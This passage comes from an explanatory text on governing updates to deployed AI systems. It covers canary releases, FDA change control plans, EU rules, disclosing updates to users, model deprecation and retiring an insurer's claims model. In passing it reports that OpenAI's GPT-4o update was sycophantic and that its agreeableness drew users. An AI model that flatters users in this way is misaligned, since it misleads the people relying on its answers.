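A bad update shows itself in under three days, while a slightly worse one takes nearly five weeks. Many organisations would be tempted to end the canary after a quiet week, and would then release the slightly worse version to everyone. (The formula is rough when errors are this few. Exact probabilities put the first row at about 130 audits, or three days, and give a simple rule: stop if six or more of the first 130 payments are wrong.)

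The insurer gets an answer sooner with a larger canary. If adjusters audit every payment, detecting the rise to 3% takes 1,400 audits and costs $2,800 in errors whatever the canary's size, but at 20% of traffic the audits take only eight days. However, the insurer would need 200 hours of adjusters' time a week, and any fault the audits miss would affect four times as many people.

The insurer should choose the canary's customers at random and keep each one on the same version throughout. It should also keep auditing the old version, so that it can distinguish a fault in the update from a wave of fraud, which would make both versions look worse. Complaints are little help at this stage because the whole system normally gets 18 a week and the canary would get about one, too few to detect even a doubling.

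Some faults take time to appear, however many payments the insurer audits. A claimant may discover an underpayment only when the builder's bill arrives, and fraudsters need time to find a new weakness. The insurer might therefore hold the update at 25% of traffic for four weeks before releasing it to everyone, because complaints start to be informative at that share. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update to everyone without such a wait, and recognised the fault only afterwards.

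Rolling back an update works only if the old version can still run. The insurer has to keep that version's model, prompt, thresholds, documents and software together, because an old model with a new prompt is a combination nobody has tested. Staff should practise switching back before each release. Rolling back does not undo decisions, so staff still have to find and correct the wrong payments the updated system made.

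### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

In the US, a company generally needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise any change to a medical device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can be such a change. *AEGIS* reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices using machine learning by June 2026, and that makers generally lock their models after authorisation. Locking a model avoids untested changes, but the model becomes outdated as conditions change.

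A law passed in December 2022 allows a way round this, the predetermined change control plan. The company describes its future changes when it first applies, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which followed a 2024 edition with the same title. A plan has three parts:

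- **Description of modifications:** a short list of specific changes, such as retraining on new patients or accepting images from another make of scanner.
- **Modification protocol:** how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks set in advance.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

The changes must stay within the device's intended use. According to the 2024 text, the protocol should state that a change will not go ahead if it fails its tests and no fault in the testing explains the failure. FDA also wants the company to compare each new version with both the last version and the original. Without the comparison to the original, a device could get slightly worse with every update and still pass each time. The guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from an authorised plan may be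 breaking the law.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update under such a plan. Fibresolve uses chest scans to help diagnose a lung-scarring disease. Its second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When these are missing, as they were for 29 of 300 test patients, it reverts to the first version. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The published figures imply that the versions disagreed on ten patients and that the new one was right about eight of them.

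The plan required the new version to meet the original device's targets (sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%) and to be no more than ten percentage points worse than the first version. That margin is generous for a device that already misses over half of cases. The improvement was too small to rule out chance, and the maker's staff helped to write the paper. Still, the study compared both versions on the same patients, with a pass mark chosen beforehand, and a hospital needs that kind of test before an update.

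Few companies use predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch (2026), *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024 alone, and *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 in radiology in 2025. Those two figures add up to more than 43, so the studies must be counting differently. A likely reason is that the FDA's database and the device's own summary did not match for nine of the 34 devices in the radiology review.

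The same review found that public summaries did not mention continuous performance monitoring or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. A hospital can therefore learn from these summaries that a device may change, but not what would prompt the change. The FDA's 2026 priorities include finalising similar guidance for all medical devices, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

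The EU AI Act has a comparable exception. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, but changes that the supplier planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be.

### What users need to know

A doctor who has worked with a system for months knows roughly when to trust it, but an update can suddenly make that knowledge wrong. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) use the title phrase for cases where an expert user cannot tell why the system now gives a different output for the same input.

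One paper describes an invented system that advises whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. New scanner software changes the images, so the supplier retrains the model. Overall performance improves slightly and no rule requires a new assessment, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Four days later, a doctor who does not know this wrongly sends a patient for monitoring instead of transfer, and the patient deteriorates. The supplier can show that the system met its requirements, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

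Announcing every update would not solve the problem, because busy staff would stop reading the notices. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold. Let m(t) be a set of measurements of the system at time t, Δ a measure of the distance between two such sets, and t₀ the launch date. The supplier discloses an update at time tᵢ if

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

where ε is the smallest change likely to affect how people should use the system. The measurements have to include behaviour in subgroups, or the stroke update would pass unannounced.

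The rule has a weakness because it compares each update with the launch version, while users are accustomed to the version being replaced. Suppose the insurer's system referred 40% of claims to adjusters at launch, and ε is five percentage points. One update raises the share to 44% and the next lowers it to 36%. Both figures are four points from the launch figure, so the rule requires no notice, even though adjusters see a change of eight points with the second update. The insurer should also compare each update with the version it replaces.

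The notice should suit the reader. For the stroke doctor, Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a one-line banner in the program with the date, a warning that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ, and a link to details. Managers would get a summary and auditors a full record, and the hospital would confirm that it had received the notice. Nobody has yet tested whether this approach helps doctors rely on a system appropriately. Of the device plans in the study by Dabek and colleagues that explained how users would hear about changes, 70% relied on labelling or instructions for use, and only 33% used a notice in the program itself.

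### When users prefer the old version

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning. GPT-5 did better on most tests and was less sycophantic, but many users were upset. Some had built their work around how GPT-4o responded, and others missed its warm tone or thought of it as a companion. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

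OpenAI ended up giving about two weeks' notice, announcing on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, that is still many people. They probably had the most to lose from the removal, but an average across all users would barely reflect its effect on them.

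Their preference does not prove that OpenAI should have kept the model. Part of GPT-4o's appeal was the agreeableness that had caused trouble earlier, and people can be attached to a system that is bad for them. But someone whose carefully tested prompts stop working suffers a real loss, even if the new model is generally better. Keeping both versions available for a while lets such users adapt and helps the supplier learn who depends on the old one and why.

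In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept the model available to paying subscribers. Preserving the parameters makes it possible to bring a model back later, but it does not help a business whose software needs the model to keep running after it is retired.

The insurer can work out how much notice it needs by adding up its release stages. One week of tests, two weeks in shadow mode, five weeks of canary release and four weeks at 25% come to 12 weeks. If its supplier gives only 60 days' notice, the insurer will have to skip part of this process unless it has already tested a replacement. It could run its fixed tests on one alternative model every quarter, so that it already has results for possible replacements when the supplier withdraws a model.

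### Switching a system off

The conditions for retiring a system are easier to agree on before anyone has a reason to defend it. The insurer might decide to retire its model if an alternative has been worth more for two quarters in a row, if the model causes serious harm that nobody can contain, or if nobody can update it any longer. The first condition may apply even to a system that works well. In the earlier comparison, written rules were worth $14,330 a week and the model $12,250. If switching to the rules cost $50,000, the extra $2,080 a week would cover that in about 24 weeks.

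Returning the work to people takes more preparation. Adjusters would need 1,000 hours a week, or 25 full-time staff, to handle the 6,000 claims that the system pays automatically. If the insurer could find only ten adjusters, they would decide 2,400 claims a week and the backlog would grow by 3,600 a week. The insurer would then need to decide which claims to handle first, such as those from families who cannot live in their homes. To keep adjusters in practice, the insurer can have them decide a random 5% of the simple claims by hand. This costs $2,500 a week and also gives an up-to-date measure of how well people do the job without the system.

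Engineers can retire a system in stages, as they would release one, moving a small share of claims off it first. They should look for other software that reads the model's scores, since a forgotten report or fraud alert may fail weeks later. They also need to close the data feeds and cancel the system's access to customer records.

A claimant may dispute a decision long after the insurer has retired the system, so the insurer needs to keep each decision, its inputs, the version that made it and any human correction for as long as a dispute is possible. It should also keep the test results, the log of changes and the reasons for retirement. According to the FDA, US rules require makers of medical devices to keep records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after its release. If the insurer owns the model, it can store a working copy and rerun a disputed claim. It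 cannot do this with a rented model, so it must save anything it may need to explain a decision before the supplier's withdrawal date.
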